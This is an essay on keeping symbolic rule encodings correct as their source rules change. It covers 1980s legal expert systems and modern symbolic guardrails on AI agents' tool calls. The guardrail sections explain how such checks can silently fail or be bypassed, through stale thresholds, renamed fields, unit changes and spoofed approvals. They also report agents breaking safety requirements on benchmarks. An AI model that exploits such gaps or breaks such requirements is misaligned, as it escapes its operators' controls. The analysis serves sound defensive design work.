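# Keeping Symbolic Safety Constraints Correct as the Rules They Encode Change

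## Rules written as programs, and how they go out of date

An expert system is a program that applies a stored set of rules to the facts of a case and returns a conclusion, for example that a patient probably has a certain infection or that a claimant qualifies for a pension. Researchers at Stanford began building these systems in the 1960s, and by the 1980s companies, government departments and law schools were building them too. The stored rules and definitions form the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts, so in principle someone can change a rule without changing the program. MYCIN, an early system that advised physicians on bacterial infections, worked roughly this way. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, described each of its rules as a pattern and an action that the program carried out when the pattern matched the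 patient's data.

Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as rules a computer could execute. In law, rules could also come from the statute itself. Leith (2010), in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, recalls research funders of the 1980s who thought it basically simple to translate the legislation, or to take some experts away for a few days and have them lay out the rules. Leith was an early and fierce critic of the field, so his account is not neutral, but he also quotes its promoters. One of them, Randall Davis, wrote in 1984 that expertise stored in a program becomes "essentially immortal". Such permanence is a poor fit for legal rules, because a parliament can repeal them within a year.

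The source text of a rule set is the statute, regulation or written policy behind it, and the encoding is the formal version that a computer executes. A company's internal procedures can also be a source text. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) counts such procedures, such as a bank's lending guidelines, as law-like for this purpose. Staff apply these guidelines to cases much as an official applies a benefits regulation, and AI agents increasingly apply them too.

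### Guardrails around AI agents

Here, an agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it either writes a message or calls a tool, which is a function that performs a task such as looking up an order, cancelling a ticket or paying out money. A guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or flags what the model is about to do. A neural guardrail uses a trained model, often a second language model, to make the decision. A symbolic guardrail executes explicit rules, so the same input always gets the same decision.

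In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue for symbolic guardrails in businesses where even one bad incident is unacceptable. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Newer models presumably have even lower rates, but a company that pays refunds may want to rule out certain payments altogether. Across three benchmarks, the researchers judged that symbolic guardrails could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly all of them with simple checks.

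Much of the remainder has what lawyers call open texture, meaning that applying the words to a new case takes judgment. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and no simple formula captures what counts as an explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A computer can enforce this substitute, but it is not quite the same rule as the airline's.

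*PL-Guard* (2026) describes a neurosymbolic guardrail in which a neural part estimates which of the policy's conditions a conversation meets, and a logic program derives the verdict from those estimates. The guardrail reduced unsafe answers compared with a language-model judge, but it refused more often when it should not have.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial product that runs these checks. It intercepts agents' tool calls and tests each against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Customers can write the rules in ordinary English, and software translates them into Cedar, a step known as autoformalization.

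### A refund rule, and where it can go wrong

Suppose a shop's written policy contains the sentence "refunds above $50 need approval", which is nearly the example that Hong and colleagues use for a constraint specific to one business. An engineer encodes it like this:

```
IF    the agent calls issue_refund
AND   amount > 50
AND   approved is not true
THEN  deny the call
```

A customer returns an $80 kettle and the agent proposes a refund. Before the refund tool runs, the guardrail checks the amount, finds no approval on file and denies the call. The agent then has to ask a supervisor. The rule does not apply to a $40 toaster, so that refund goes through.

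Even in something this small, error can enter at four points.

Translating the source text into code is one way to introduce errors. "Above $50" and "$50 or more" differ by a single symbol in code, so they are easy to confuse. The tutorial example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its code tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. This error does little harm, but it appears in a vendor's own documentation, in a rule one line long.

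The rule also depends on the step that turns raw events into typed facts, here a number called `amount` and a yes-or-no value called `approved`. If the guardrail took `approved` from the conversation, a customer could make it true by typing that the manager had agreed. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats every proposed call as untrusted. Its guardrail takes facts from the shop's database and a log of earlier events, and it accepts each customer confirmation only once and for one exact action.

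The rules must also combine correctly to turn facts into a decision, and computer science handles this step best. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, and proved that the guardrail allows a call only when the formal policy does. If data is missing or malformed, the guardrail denies the call, which is known as failing closed.

Finally, the guardrail has to apply the right version of a rule. Suppose the shop lowers the threshold to $30 from 1 March. A customer asks for a $40 refund on 27 February, and the agent handles it on 2 March. Which threshold applies depends on whether the policy counts from the request or from the payment, so the encoding needs that date among its facts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends versioning policies and logging the active version at every step, so that a reviewer can later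 reproduce a decision. The reviewer could tell from the log which version the guardrail used, but not whether it was the right one. In the same proposal, policy changes reach all agents immediately, which suits an urgent correction better than an amendment passed in January to take effect in March.

### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is an amendment. Suppose the shop lowers its threshold to $30 from 1 March, but nobody edits the encoding. $40 refunds then go out without approval. The program reports no error, and customers don't complain because they got their money. If the shop had instead raised the threshold to $100, the outdated rule would have kept blocking $80 refunds, and staff would soon have heard about it. Complaints tend to expose an outdated rule that is too strict, but one that is too lax can stay in use for years.

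Unlike an amendment, a ruling can change what a rule means without changing its text. Suppose a court, or the shop's head office, decides that store credit counts as a refund. The agent issues store credit through a different tool, `issue_credit`, which the rule does not mention, so a $200 credit passes unchecked. Comparing the old and new policy documents would not reveal the problem, because the wording is the same. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, describes such changes as ordinary in case law, where a new decision can broaden or narrow a concept and recast the cases before it. These changes happen when a case happens to come up. Bench-Capon and Coenen contrasted them with changes to payroll software, whose tax rates and thresholds change at regular intervals and with plenty of notice.

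An exception can also appear in a separate document. A product-recall memo allows refunds of up to $200 on recalled goods without approval, but the person who maintains the refund rule never sees it. The guardrail keeps denying a refund on the $80 kettle, which has now been recalled, and to the agent this looks like any other denial. If the memo had instead required approval for every gift card refund, however small, the guardrail would have silently let those refunds through because it lacked the new rule.

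An engineer who learns of the memo might try the obvious repair, which is to add a new permission for recalled goods. The refunds will still be blocked, because in Cedar a rule that forbids always overrides a rule that permits. The engineer has to write the exception into the prohibition itself.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures (2026)*, a case study of the written rules and automatic checks that steer AI coding agents, found that drift was the largest class of recorded failures, at 40.7%. Drift occurs when an updated policy or a renamed script makes statements in other files wrong. A single audit by a language model missed half of the drift. The study covered one project, so the exact share may not carry over to other settings.

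In the last kind of change, the rule's text and meaning stay the same but the data it reads changes. For example, the supplier of the refund tool might rename `amount` to `refund_total`. The effect depends on how the guardrail handles errors. One that fails closed denies every refund, and the shop finds out within the hour. Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, and denies the request if no remaining rule permits it. Two policies that gave the same results before the rename can therefore give different results after it. If the shop wrote a single permission ("allow a refund if the amount is $50 or less, or if it has approval"), that rule produces an error when it looks for the amount, and Cedar denies every refund. If the shop wrote a general permission to make refunds plus a prohibition on large unapproved ones, Cedar ignores the prohibition and allows an unapproved $800 refund.

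A change of unit can be even harder to notice, because it may not cause any error. If the tool counts refunds in cents, a $50 limit is encoded as 5,000. If a new release counts in dollars, an $800 refund arrives as 800 and passes the check.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found real cases of this sort. One involves a GitHub server that agents can use to create code repositories. A request that omits the privacy field creates a private repository in version 1.4.0 of the server but a public one in version 1.3.0. An agent can write its request for the newer version and send it to a machine still running the older one. Any guardrail that inspects the request will find the call valid in both cases. The surrounding software doesn't reliably detect such changes either. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a trial in which a file-reading tool lost a safety restriction and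 gained a new input field mid-session. The standard Python toolkit for connecting agents to tools sent the widened call anyway, and a scanner meant to catch altered tools gave no warning because it compared only their descriptions.

Researchers have begun to test agents on changing policies, mostly with changes that are visible in the text. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) covers changed values or owners, new scenarios, withdrawn clauses and renamed labels. None of these matches the store-credit ruling, where the meaning changes but the wording does not.

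### Verification and validation

Verification checks that an encoding is internally sound, while validation checks that it matches the meaning of its source text. Software documentation often blurs the two. For example, Cedar's "validation" checks the rules against a declared data format, which is verification in this sense. It catches a misspelled field name, and would catch the renamed `amount` if someone updated the declared format and ran the check again, but it cannot catch a wrong threshold.

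Bench-Capon and Coenen listed the defects that verification should look for: redundant rules, missing rules, contradictions, and what they called soft inconsistency. An example of soft inconsistency is a refund rule that requires approval for recalled goods alongside another that says recalled goods need none. The two rules are logically consistent, because both hold if no goods are ever recalled. Detecting the defect requires knowing that recalls happen, which the rules don't state.

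On 2 March, the shop's encoding still has 50 where the policy has 30, so it contains a repealed rule, yet it passes every check. The rule has no contradictions, every field name is right, and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together, could confirm that every possible refund gets exactly one decision.

Regression tests, which rerun past cases with their expected answers after each change, do not automatically catch an outdated encoding. The expected answers also come from the source text, so they go out of date with it. If the shop's tests expect a $40 refund to be allowed without approval, the outdated encoding passes. The test then fails when somebody corrects the threshold, and a hurried engineer might well undo the correction.

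*LEANGUARD* shows how far encoded rules can differ from the written policy even with a machine-checked proof. Without the guardrail, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and with it they carried out none, but this count covers only violations of the encoded rules. When a language model judged the same runs against the written policy, it flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guardrail and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining flags come from requirements that nobody had encoded, and the judge also makes mistakes. Two encoded rules are stricter than the written policy, and they alone accounted for 164 blocked calls. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the reviewed policy, whose rules a model drafted and people corrected by hand.

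### Three old failures, put as questions

Accounts of why legal expert systems faded usually name three causes, which recent papers still repeat. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) cites brittleness and the labour of turning statutes into code, and *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) adds that large rule sets are hard to extend without disturbing what already works. Any encoding, old or new, can be checked for these three problems.

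A program is brittle if it tends to give wrong answers, or none, on cases its authors did not foresee. McCarthy gave an example of each from MYCIN. When given the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished, it returned "unrecognized response". For cholera, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, and the patient would probably have died of the untreated diarrhoea before the two weeks were over. It therefore matters what a system does with an unforeseen case and whether anyone would notice.

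Bench-Capon and Coenen thought the cost of maintaining systems that encode regulations was a greater barrier to everyday use than the difficulty of building them. A program that diagnoses faults in a machine stays useful for as long as the machine does, and its owners mostly add rules. A change in regulations, however, can make existing rules wrong, so nobody could say how long an investment in such a system would last. Their remedy began with structural correspondence, a layout in which each encoded rule matches one identifiable piece of the source text. The questions for any system are therefore how much work one amendment causes and how the person who must do that work finds out that it is needed.

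The third cause is dependence on experts. Bench-Capon recalls that classic legal systems were built by a lawyer and a computer specialist working together. Such pairs were scarce. Language models can now draft the rules, which may ease the shortage or only shift it to the people who check the drafts. Who has to read an encoding before it goes into use, and could the organisation keep it correct if that person left?

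Leith argues that legal expert systems also fell out of use because their builders never found out what lawyers and judges needed. He points to MYCIN, which did well in the laboratory but went unused on the wards because physicians preferred to decide for themselves how to work. A legal expert system may therefore have fallen out of use even though its rules were up to date.

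## The British Nationality Act program and the Latent Damage System

Two British projects of the 1980s took their legal rules from different sources. A group at Imperial College London wrote a program from the text of the British Nationality Act 1981. The lawyer Philip Capper and Richard Susskind, a specialist in computers and law, built the Latent Damage System from what Capper knew about a difficult area of negligence law.

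The British Nationality Act came into force on 1 January 1983 and sets out who is a British citizen. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) say they chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and too new for the courts to have interpreted. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without help from a lawyer. The complete Act came to about 500 rules. The group's microcomputer could hold only about 150 of them, so the working demonstration covered just the ways of acquiring British citizenship.

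### One subsection, line by line

The group wrote its rules in the form that Prolog, a programming language based on logic, can execute. Each rule has a conclusion, the word "if", and the conditions that together establish the conclusion. Under section 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. The rule for it has five lines:

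| Words of section 1(1) | Line of the rule |
|---|---|
| "shall be a British citizen" | x acquires British citizenship on date y by sect. 1.1 |
| "born in the United Kingdom" | if x was born in the U.K. |
| "at the time of birth" | and x was born on date y |
| "after commencement" | and y is after or on commencement |
| "his father or mother is" a citizen or settled | and x has a parent who qualifies under 1.1 on date y |

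Here x stands for any person and y for any date. Because y appears in both the third and last lines, the parent must qualify on the day of the birth. It is not enough for a father to become a citizen a week later. Two further rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled residents. Two more state that a parent is a mother or a father, which is common knowledge but must be written into the program.

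An earlier version of the rule concluded only that x is a British citizen, with no date or section number. Then the group reached section 1(3), which lets a child register as a citizen if a parent later becomes a citizen or settles, provided that the child is not already a citizen under subsection (1) or (2). Applying this section requires a record of which subsection made someone a citizen, and when, so the group changed the conclusions of rules it had already written. It also had to assume that citizenship under section 1(1) begins at birth, because the Act gives no starting date.

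### Where the facts come from

To answer a query, Prolog starts from the conclusion and tries to prove each of its conditions in turn. If no rule or stored fact settles a condition, the program prompts the user for the answer.

In the published example, the program determines whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. It asks for his date of birth (3 May 1983), whether he was born in the UK, and who his father is. The user types "why", and the program displays the chain of rules that led to the question. The user then names William as the father, and the program asks similar questions about him. William was born before the Act, so he is a British citizen only if section 11(1) converted his older status when the Act took effect. That depends on whether, on the last day of 1982, he was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right of abode under the Immigration Act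 1971 "as then in force". The user says yes, and the program confirms that Peter was a citizen.

The program accepts a yes about right of abode just as it accepts a date of birth, although right of abode is a legal conclusion under another statute, in the version that applied on one particular day. Sergot and colleagues suggested that a human expert or a separate encoding of the 1971 Act could supply the answer. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a 2022 assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, lists as one of the program's limits that it treats the Act as a single instrument, although other legal provisions can alter the Act's effects over time.

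### Negation as failure

Many legal rules apply unless an exception does. Prolog handles exceptions with negation as failure, treating "not Q" as true when every way of showing Q has failed. If the program cannot show that William falls under one of the exceptions in section 11(2), it concludes that he doesn't. This works well enough for exceptions, and an official processing a form would probably do the same.

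Negation as failure gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious encoding uses two negatives, making the baby a citizen if the program cannot show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program finds no qualifying parent and concludes, by negation as failure, that the baby was not born to one. This counts as showing the contrary, so the program does not treat the baby as a citizen, even though Parliament wrote the subsection to make such babies citizens.

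The group repaired the rule by requiring evidence for the inner negative condition. The program now concludes that a baby was not born to a qualifying parent only if it has identified both the father and the mother and neither qualifies. If either is unknown, the baby is a citizen. Establishing by rule that an identified parent does not qualify would have meant checking every possible way of being a citizen or settled. That was impractical, so the user supplies the answer, a solution the group called "not entirely satisfactory". The group also noticed that if foreign parents turned up later, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion that the child was a citizen, although the Act made no provision for this.

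Negation as failure matters even more once the law changes. Kowalski pointed out in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* that it turns every "if" into "only if", whether or not anyone intended that. If Parliament adds a new route to citizenship and nobody encodes it, the program will report that people who qualify by that route have no claim. Parliament added such a route in 2002 with section 4C, which lets some people born between 1961 and 1983 register because they have a British mother. If a new exception is not encoded, the program will wrongly apply the general rule to people the exception excludes. Kowalski proposed restricting negation as failure to terms explicitly declared to be completely defined. That would help, although someone would have to recheck each declaration after every amendment.

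Prolog rules also cannot have negative conclusions, which makes prohibitions awkward to encode. Section 40 allowed the Home Secretary to take away a person's citizenship on certain grounds. Subsection (5) forbade this unless he was satisfied that it was not conducive to the public good for the person to remain a citizen. Kowalski's method adds this condition to the rules for subsections (1) and (3) instead of giving subsection (5) its own rule. The program gives the right answers but loses structural correspondence, so an engineer who needs to change subsection (5) has to find it inside two other rules. Parliament replaced all of section 40 in 2002.

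### Vague terms

The Act uses phrases such as "good character" without defining them, and the group chose not to define them either. The program assumes that a vague condition holds and includes the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This avoids wrong conclusions about anyone's character but leaves users to judge it without the program's help. That limitation doesn't matter for a birth under section 1(1), where the answer depends on dates, places and parents. It matters more in naturalisation, where character may be the only thing in dispute.

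To give more help, a builder has to add rules of thumb, and these make the program brittle. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, gives an example from British social security law. A late claim for benefit succeeds only if the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Past cases establish that being confined to the house by illness is good cause, unless the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably have sent the claim in. Suppose an encoder writes rules based on cases showing that a twelve-year-old could have posted the claim and a three-year-old could not. The rules don't cover a claimant who lives with a six-year-old. To extend them, the encoder would need a model of child development, and perhaps of the distance to the post box, neither of which the legislation mentions.

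Legislators often leave terms open on purpose. Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, recalls a case from his time at the Department of Health and Social Security. One benefit went to married women who were too ill to do "a substantial amount" of their normal household duties. The drafters wanted the wording to be flexible, but adjudicators' decisions varied too widely. A tribunal then issued a definitive interpretation that was more generous than the policy makers had intended, so they had the legislation amended to restore their original purpose.

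Adjudicators first applied the phrase "substantial amount" inconsistently, then the tribunal changed its meaning without any change to the text, and finally the text was amended. An encoding that asked the user about the "substantial amount" would have needed editing only after the amendment, though its users would have needed to know about the tribunal's decision. An encoding that included the adjudicators' rules of thumb would also have needed editing after that decision. Leaving a vague term to the user therefore makes a program easier to keep up to date but less useful.

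### What the group claimed

Sergot and colleagues claimed to have shown that Prolog could express a real statute and apply it mechanically to individual cases, with explanations. They thought the same technique could help drafters find ambiguities in a law and test its consequences before it takes effect. Home Office officials who had worked on the Act made a similar remark when they saw the program in January 1984. The group did not claim to simulate legal reasoning and did not intend to build a finished system. It tried the program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people.

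The paper is slightly inconsistent about maintenance. It lists ease of modification among the advantages of writing knowledge in logic, and its authors expected the close resemblance between rules and text to make the encoding easier to maintain. But it also reports that once there were hundreds of rules, "incorporating even a minor change was not always easy". Whether a change was simple or forced a major restructuring was "largely a matter of luck", and usually depended on whether the authors had happened to choose a convenient term at the start.

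The group had to revise its encoding of "parent" before Parliament had amended anything. Section 50(9) made a man the father of his legitimate children only, while a woman was the mother of all of hers. Encoding that took a minor adjustment. But under section 47 a child could become legitimate when the parents later married, so a man could become a child's father, for the purposes of the Act, years after the birth. The group therefore had to replace "z is a parent of x" with "z is a parent of x on a date" and modify every rule that used the term.

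### A new definition of "father"

Parliament changed these provisions in the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002. Section 9 of that Act removed section 47 and replaced section 50(9), so the definition of a father no longer depends on legitimacy. A child's father is now the man married to the mother at the time of the birth, or a man whom the law on fertility treatment treats as the father. If there is no such man, the father is anyone who meets the requirements for proof of paternity set by regulations.

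The change took effect on 1 July 2006, more than three and a half years after the Act became law, and applies only to children born on or after that date. For example, if a baby was born in London to an unmarried British father and a mother who was neither a citizen nor settled, it was a British citizen at birth if it was born on 1 July 2006 and the father could prove paternity, but not if it was born a day earlier.

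An engineer can't simply delete the old definition, because it still governs everyone born earlier. The encoding needs both, each with a condition on the date of birth. In the style of the 1986 rules, part of it might look like this:

```
z is father of x on date d
    if x was born on date b
    and b is before 1 July 2006
    and x is a legitimate child of z on date d

z is father of x on date d
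    if x was born on date b
    and b is on or after 1 July 2006
    and z was married to the mother of x on date b
```

The section 47 rules on later marriage also stay, but only for the earlier births. The program needs two more rules, one for fertility treatment and one for proof of paternity. The paternity rule applies only when the mother had no husband and nobody counts as the father through fertility treatment. These conditions bring back an old difficulty with negation as failure, because a program that has no record of a marriage will treat the mother as unmarried and may accept the wrong man as the father. The paternity rule also depends on regulations, which ministers can alter without changing the wording of the Act.

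The rules for section 1(1), later registration and citizenship by descent all mention parents. If they share one definition of "parent", nobody has to rewrite them when that definition changes, but their results still change, so each rule needs to be tested again. The repaired rule for abandoned babies refers to the father and mother directly instead of using that definition, so it needs a separate test.

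The group left the complications of illegitimacy out of the published dialogue with Peter to make it easier to follow, so this simplified version just asks who Peter's father is. The 2002 Act would not require any change to the simplified version's rules, but it would change the correct answer to that question. If Peter had been born in 2007 to a woman married to someone other than William, a user who named William because he was the biological father would be wrong in law, and the program would not detect the error.

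### The Latent Damage System

Damage is latent when it exists but nobody has noticed it yet, such as a cracked foundation under a house that looks sound. The usual time limit for suing could run out before the owner knew about the damage. The Latent Damage Act 1986 added a further period of three years, starting when the owner could have discovered the damage, with a final cut-off after fifteen years. The statute was short, but a reviewer complained in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly (*Book Review*) that the same facts could now give rise to nine different limitation periods.

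Capper had written the first book on the statute. He supplied the system's rules, mostly from his reading of the case law, and he and Susskind entered them into Crystal, a commercial expert system shell (an inference engine sold without any rules in it). Bench-Capon says that judgments went through a considerable degree of processing before they became rules. The rules were therefore an expert's digest of the law, with no simple link back to the sources.

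Susskind believed that legal philosophy had guided this work and listed eleven ways it had helped, including drawing out and structuring the expert's academic knowledge. Bench-Capon doubted that theory was essential to any of them. Nobody had built the same system without the theory, so there was nothing to compare it with.

Butterworths published the system as a hardback book with two floppy disks in a packet at the back, for £64.50. In a June 1988 advertisement in The Knowledge Engineering Review, the publisher promised that it would make accessible "the valuable and scarce resource of legal expertise". It was meant for lawyers who already knew the law of negligence. Susskind estimated that such a lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the Act, but could solve a problem with the system in five to ten minutes. Capper was sometimes surprised by the system's output but decided on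 reflection that it was right, which suggests that the rules combined correctly in situations he had not thought through. However, this evidence comes from the people who built the system, and Capper was checking answers based on rules he had supplied.

In July 1990, two years after the disks went on sale, the House of Lords decided Murphy v Brentwood District Council. The council had approved a faulty design for the foundations of a house, and the owner had sold it at a loss. The court overruled its own 1977 decision in Anns v Merton and held that the council did not have to compensate him, because his loss was purely economic. The judgment did not change the limitation periods, but it meant that many owners of defective buildings, the people the 1986 Act was largely for, no longer had a claim. The periods still mattered in other negligence cases, such as claims against careless surveyors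 or solicitors.

The effect of Murphy on the Latent Damage System depends on which questions the system's rules settled and which they left to the user. Any rule that assumed an owner had a claim against a council was wrong from the day of the decision. If the rules left the lawyer to judge whether a claim existed, they stayed correct, but a lawyer who had not heard of Murphy could get an accurate deadline for a claim that was bound to fail. To find the affected rules, someone with knowledge like Capper's would have had to read them all and work out which depended on Anns. Butterworths would then have had to post new disks to everyone who had bought the old ones.

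### Leith's criticisms and the replies

Philip Leith began a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and turned against them while writing it. His 1986 article "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming" attacked the Imperial College work so fiercely that the journal felt it had to distance itself from the article. The argument spread to The Guardian, where Kowalski replied in April 1987. According to Leith, Sergot later dismissed the attack as wrong on most or all counts. Leith answers that logic programming faded anyway, and quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that it had "failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises". But Kowalski was referring to the hope that logic programming would replace ordinary programming languages, so his admission doesn't settle whether a statute can usefully become a logic program.

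Leith's objections to the logic itself are his weakest. He argues that the "if" in a Prolog rule misrepresents how conditionals work, and illustrates this with a rule from the nationality program. But that rule was a first approximation, which the group had replaced in the same paper. Bench-Capon explained such rules better in 1994, in reply to a similar attack by Robert Moles. On his account, a rule in a program only permits a conclusion, and the user still decides whether each condition holds. A judge who uses the system can refuse to accept a condition, and an adviser can only predict what the judge will accept. Bench-Capon conceded that Moles's points might be fair criticisms of the original nationality program, which he thought represented a rather extreme view.

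A more serious objection is that lawyers argue over the law rather than just looking it up. Leith and John Morison interviewed barristers, and one who specialised in licensing said that the courts had defined every word of the statute and that clients would pay to fight over any of it. Others thought that most cases depended on the judge. Leith imagines two lawyers in court, each with a printout in favour of their own side.

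Barristers, however, see the cases that people chose to contest. Bench-Capon replied in 1989 that most legal decisions never reach a court. Officials without legal qualifications make them, in fields such as benefits and tax, and usually nobody disputes what the rule means. Kowalski and Sergot made a similar distinction in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought a system with one fixed interpretation could help with routine administration, but that advising citizens or testing proposed laws required systems that represent several conflicting interpretations.

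Part of this objection would stand even if the law never changed, because two lawyers could dispute "good cause" indefinitely under an unamended statute with no new precedents. The rest concerns how the law changes. Leith describes it as constantly being reinterpreted, in small steps as well as large ones, while an encoding stays as written. Murphy was a large step that every lawyer heard about. A run of minor tribunal decisions would be harder to follow, and these can affect even routine work, as the household duties case showed.

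Leith's complaint that builders never studied their users is unrelated to changes in the law. One of his examples is a sentencing system for magistrates' courts, whose designer expected it to free magistrates from remembering legal authorities. The system never got beyond a demonstration, and Leith doubts that remembering the law was ever the hard part of a magistrate's job.

In the next project to use the Imperial College approach, an encoding of British Supplementary Benefit law, the builders gave users more thought. Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues report in *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers* that they distinguished what clerks, solicitors and claimants would each want from the system. The builders encoded 90% of some 600 pages in two months, though nobody evaluated the result.

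Leith also holds that there was never any real success, but Bench-Capon describes a counterexample, a system that the Department of Social Security used to forecast people's retirement pensions. Clerks were slow and made mistakes because the rules were complicated and they tended to overlook the rare ones. The system handled more than 300,000 cases a year and paid back its development cost in less than a year. It avoided brittleness by handling only routine cases and sending anyone who had worked abroad to a human. Leith could fairly reply that this was hardly an expert in a box, since Bench-Capon himself says that the system needed no judgement and that its builders could have written it in a conventional programming language.

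Leith says that the fear of being sued put companies off selling legal advice systems to the public. He gives no example, but the Latent Damage System fits the pattern, because Butterworths sold it to lawyers, who remain responsible for the advice they give. A seller would face this risk even if the law never changed, since the rules might be wrong from the start. Amendments increase the risk, because a program that was correct when the customer bought it can become wrong later, at a time the seller does not control.

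Leith's remaining explanation is money. The Alvey Programme, a government scheme to rescue the British computer industry, spent £200 million of public funds and drew in nearly as much from companies. In his view, researchers wrote whatever proposals it would pay for, and other kinds of legal computing were starved of funding. Kowalski's paper on negation acknowledges Alvey support. The nationality program itself does not look extravagant, since one student did the translation in a summer.

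Research funding is poorly suited to encoding law that changes, because researchers get grants and publications for showing that something can be done, and much less for keeping it correct afterwards. Computers large enough to run all 500 nationality rules were on sale by 1986, but the group had not moved its translation of the Act to one of them and had gone on to encode other legislation instead. Nobody depended on the program's answers, so nobody had a reason to update it when Parliament amended the Act.

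## British Coal's injury claims and the first maintenance tools

British Coal, the state-owned company that ran most of Britain's coal mines, handled compensation claims from employees injured at work. Unlike the nationality program, a system for the company's claims staff would have had users who relied on its answers every week. Around 1990, British Coal joined the University of Liverpool and the computer manufacturer ICL in a two-year project called MAKE (Maintenance Assistance for Knowledge Engineers), which used the injury claims to test ways of keeping an encoding correct.

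Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen, the Liverpool researchers on the project, thought maintenance was the main barrier to everyday use of such systems. They argued this largely by ruling out lack of demand and difficulty of construction. Organisations wanted the systems, and a prominent member of the British government's computing agency had written that they might matter more to administration than anything since the computer itself. The British Nationality Act program and a few working systems had shown that developers could build them.

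They granted that the problem was partly organisational, because a program that takes its user through a series of questions to a conclusion doesn't suit many office tasks. This is close to Leith's complaint that users were neglected. Their argument is plausible, but they name no organisation that rejected a system because of the maintenance it needed.

### Up to a hundred changes a year

What they did have was a count. In a typical year, the staff who handled British Coal's claims had to absorb these changes:

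| Kind of change | Number per year |
|---|---|
| Court judgments in British Coal cases | 10 to 20 |
| Judgments about other employers that also affected British Coal | 5 |
| Statutory instruments (regulations, usually made by ministers) | up to 20 |
| Technical instructions | 10 |
| British Coal's own policy decisions | 10 to 15 |
| Changes in medical opinion, outside bodies' policies and views of working methods | about 30 |

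In a year with the full 20 statutory instruments, the total is between 85 and 100, nearly two a week. The last row includes some events that are not changes in the law. For example, doctors might accept that a substance causes dermatitis, or a firm of solicitors might start issuing writs whenever a claim went unsettled for too long. Because the changes arrived at unpredictable times, Bench-Capon and Coenen thought a single annual update would be unacceptable.

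The figures cover one employer, and the last row is British Coal's own estimate. They also count events rather than the rules affected. Many of the changes were minor, and one judgment might affect several rules or none.

The best-known case with a count of rules comes from outside law. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure the computers it sold. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the system grew over seven years to 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from the company, that 40% to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed each year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

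Bench-Capon and Coenen changed their minds about XCON. When they first presented their argument, at a conference in December 1990 (proceedings published as *Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, van Noortwijk, Schmidt and Winkels, 1991), they cited XCON and MYCIN as systems whose engineers could perhaps get by with simply adding rules. By 1992 they were citing XCON's ever-growing maintenance team as a sign that maintenance was hard outside law too.

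XCON also counts a little against their main claim. Digital kept the system in service for years despite a rate of change that looks higher than British Coal's, presumably because the system was worth more than the maintenance team cost. Some owners will pay for heavy maintenance, and it is a barrier mainly for organisations that can't predict the cost or would gain less from the system.

### Men aged 108 and women over 103

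Bench-Capon and Coenen used a pension that was already dying out to explain what makes an encoding hard to maintain. Section 39(1) of the Social Security Act gave a Category C retirement pension to anyone who was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948 and met certain other conditions. Section 27(1) defined pensionable age as 65 for a man and 60 for a woman.

A man who had reached 65 by that date was born before 5 July 1883, and a woman who had reached 60 was born before 5 July 1888. In July 1991 the youngest of these men were 108 and the youngest of the women 103. If the claim form gave the claimant's age, an official who regularly decided such claims would just allow those from men aged 108 and women over 103 instead of working through two sections each time. A knowledge engineer who interviewed this official would probably write that down as the rule.

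The people entitled to the pension stay the same, but they get older, so someone would have to amend the rule every 5 July. The rule becomes inaccurate even before the next amendment is due. A man born on 1 January 1884 was only 64 on the qualifying date, so he has no claim, but the rule treats him as entitled once he turns 108 on 1 January 1992.

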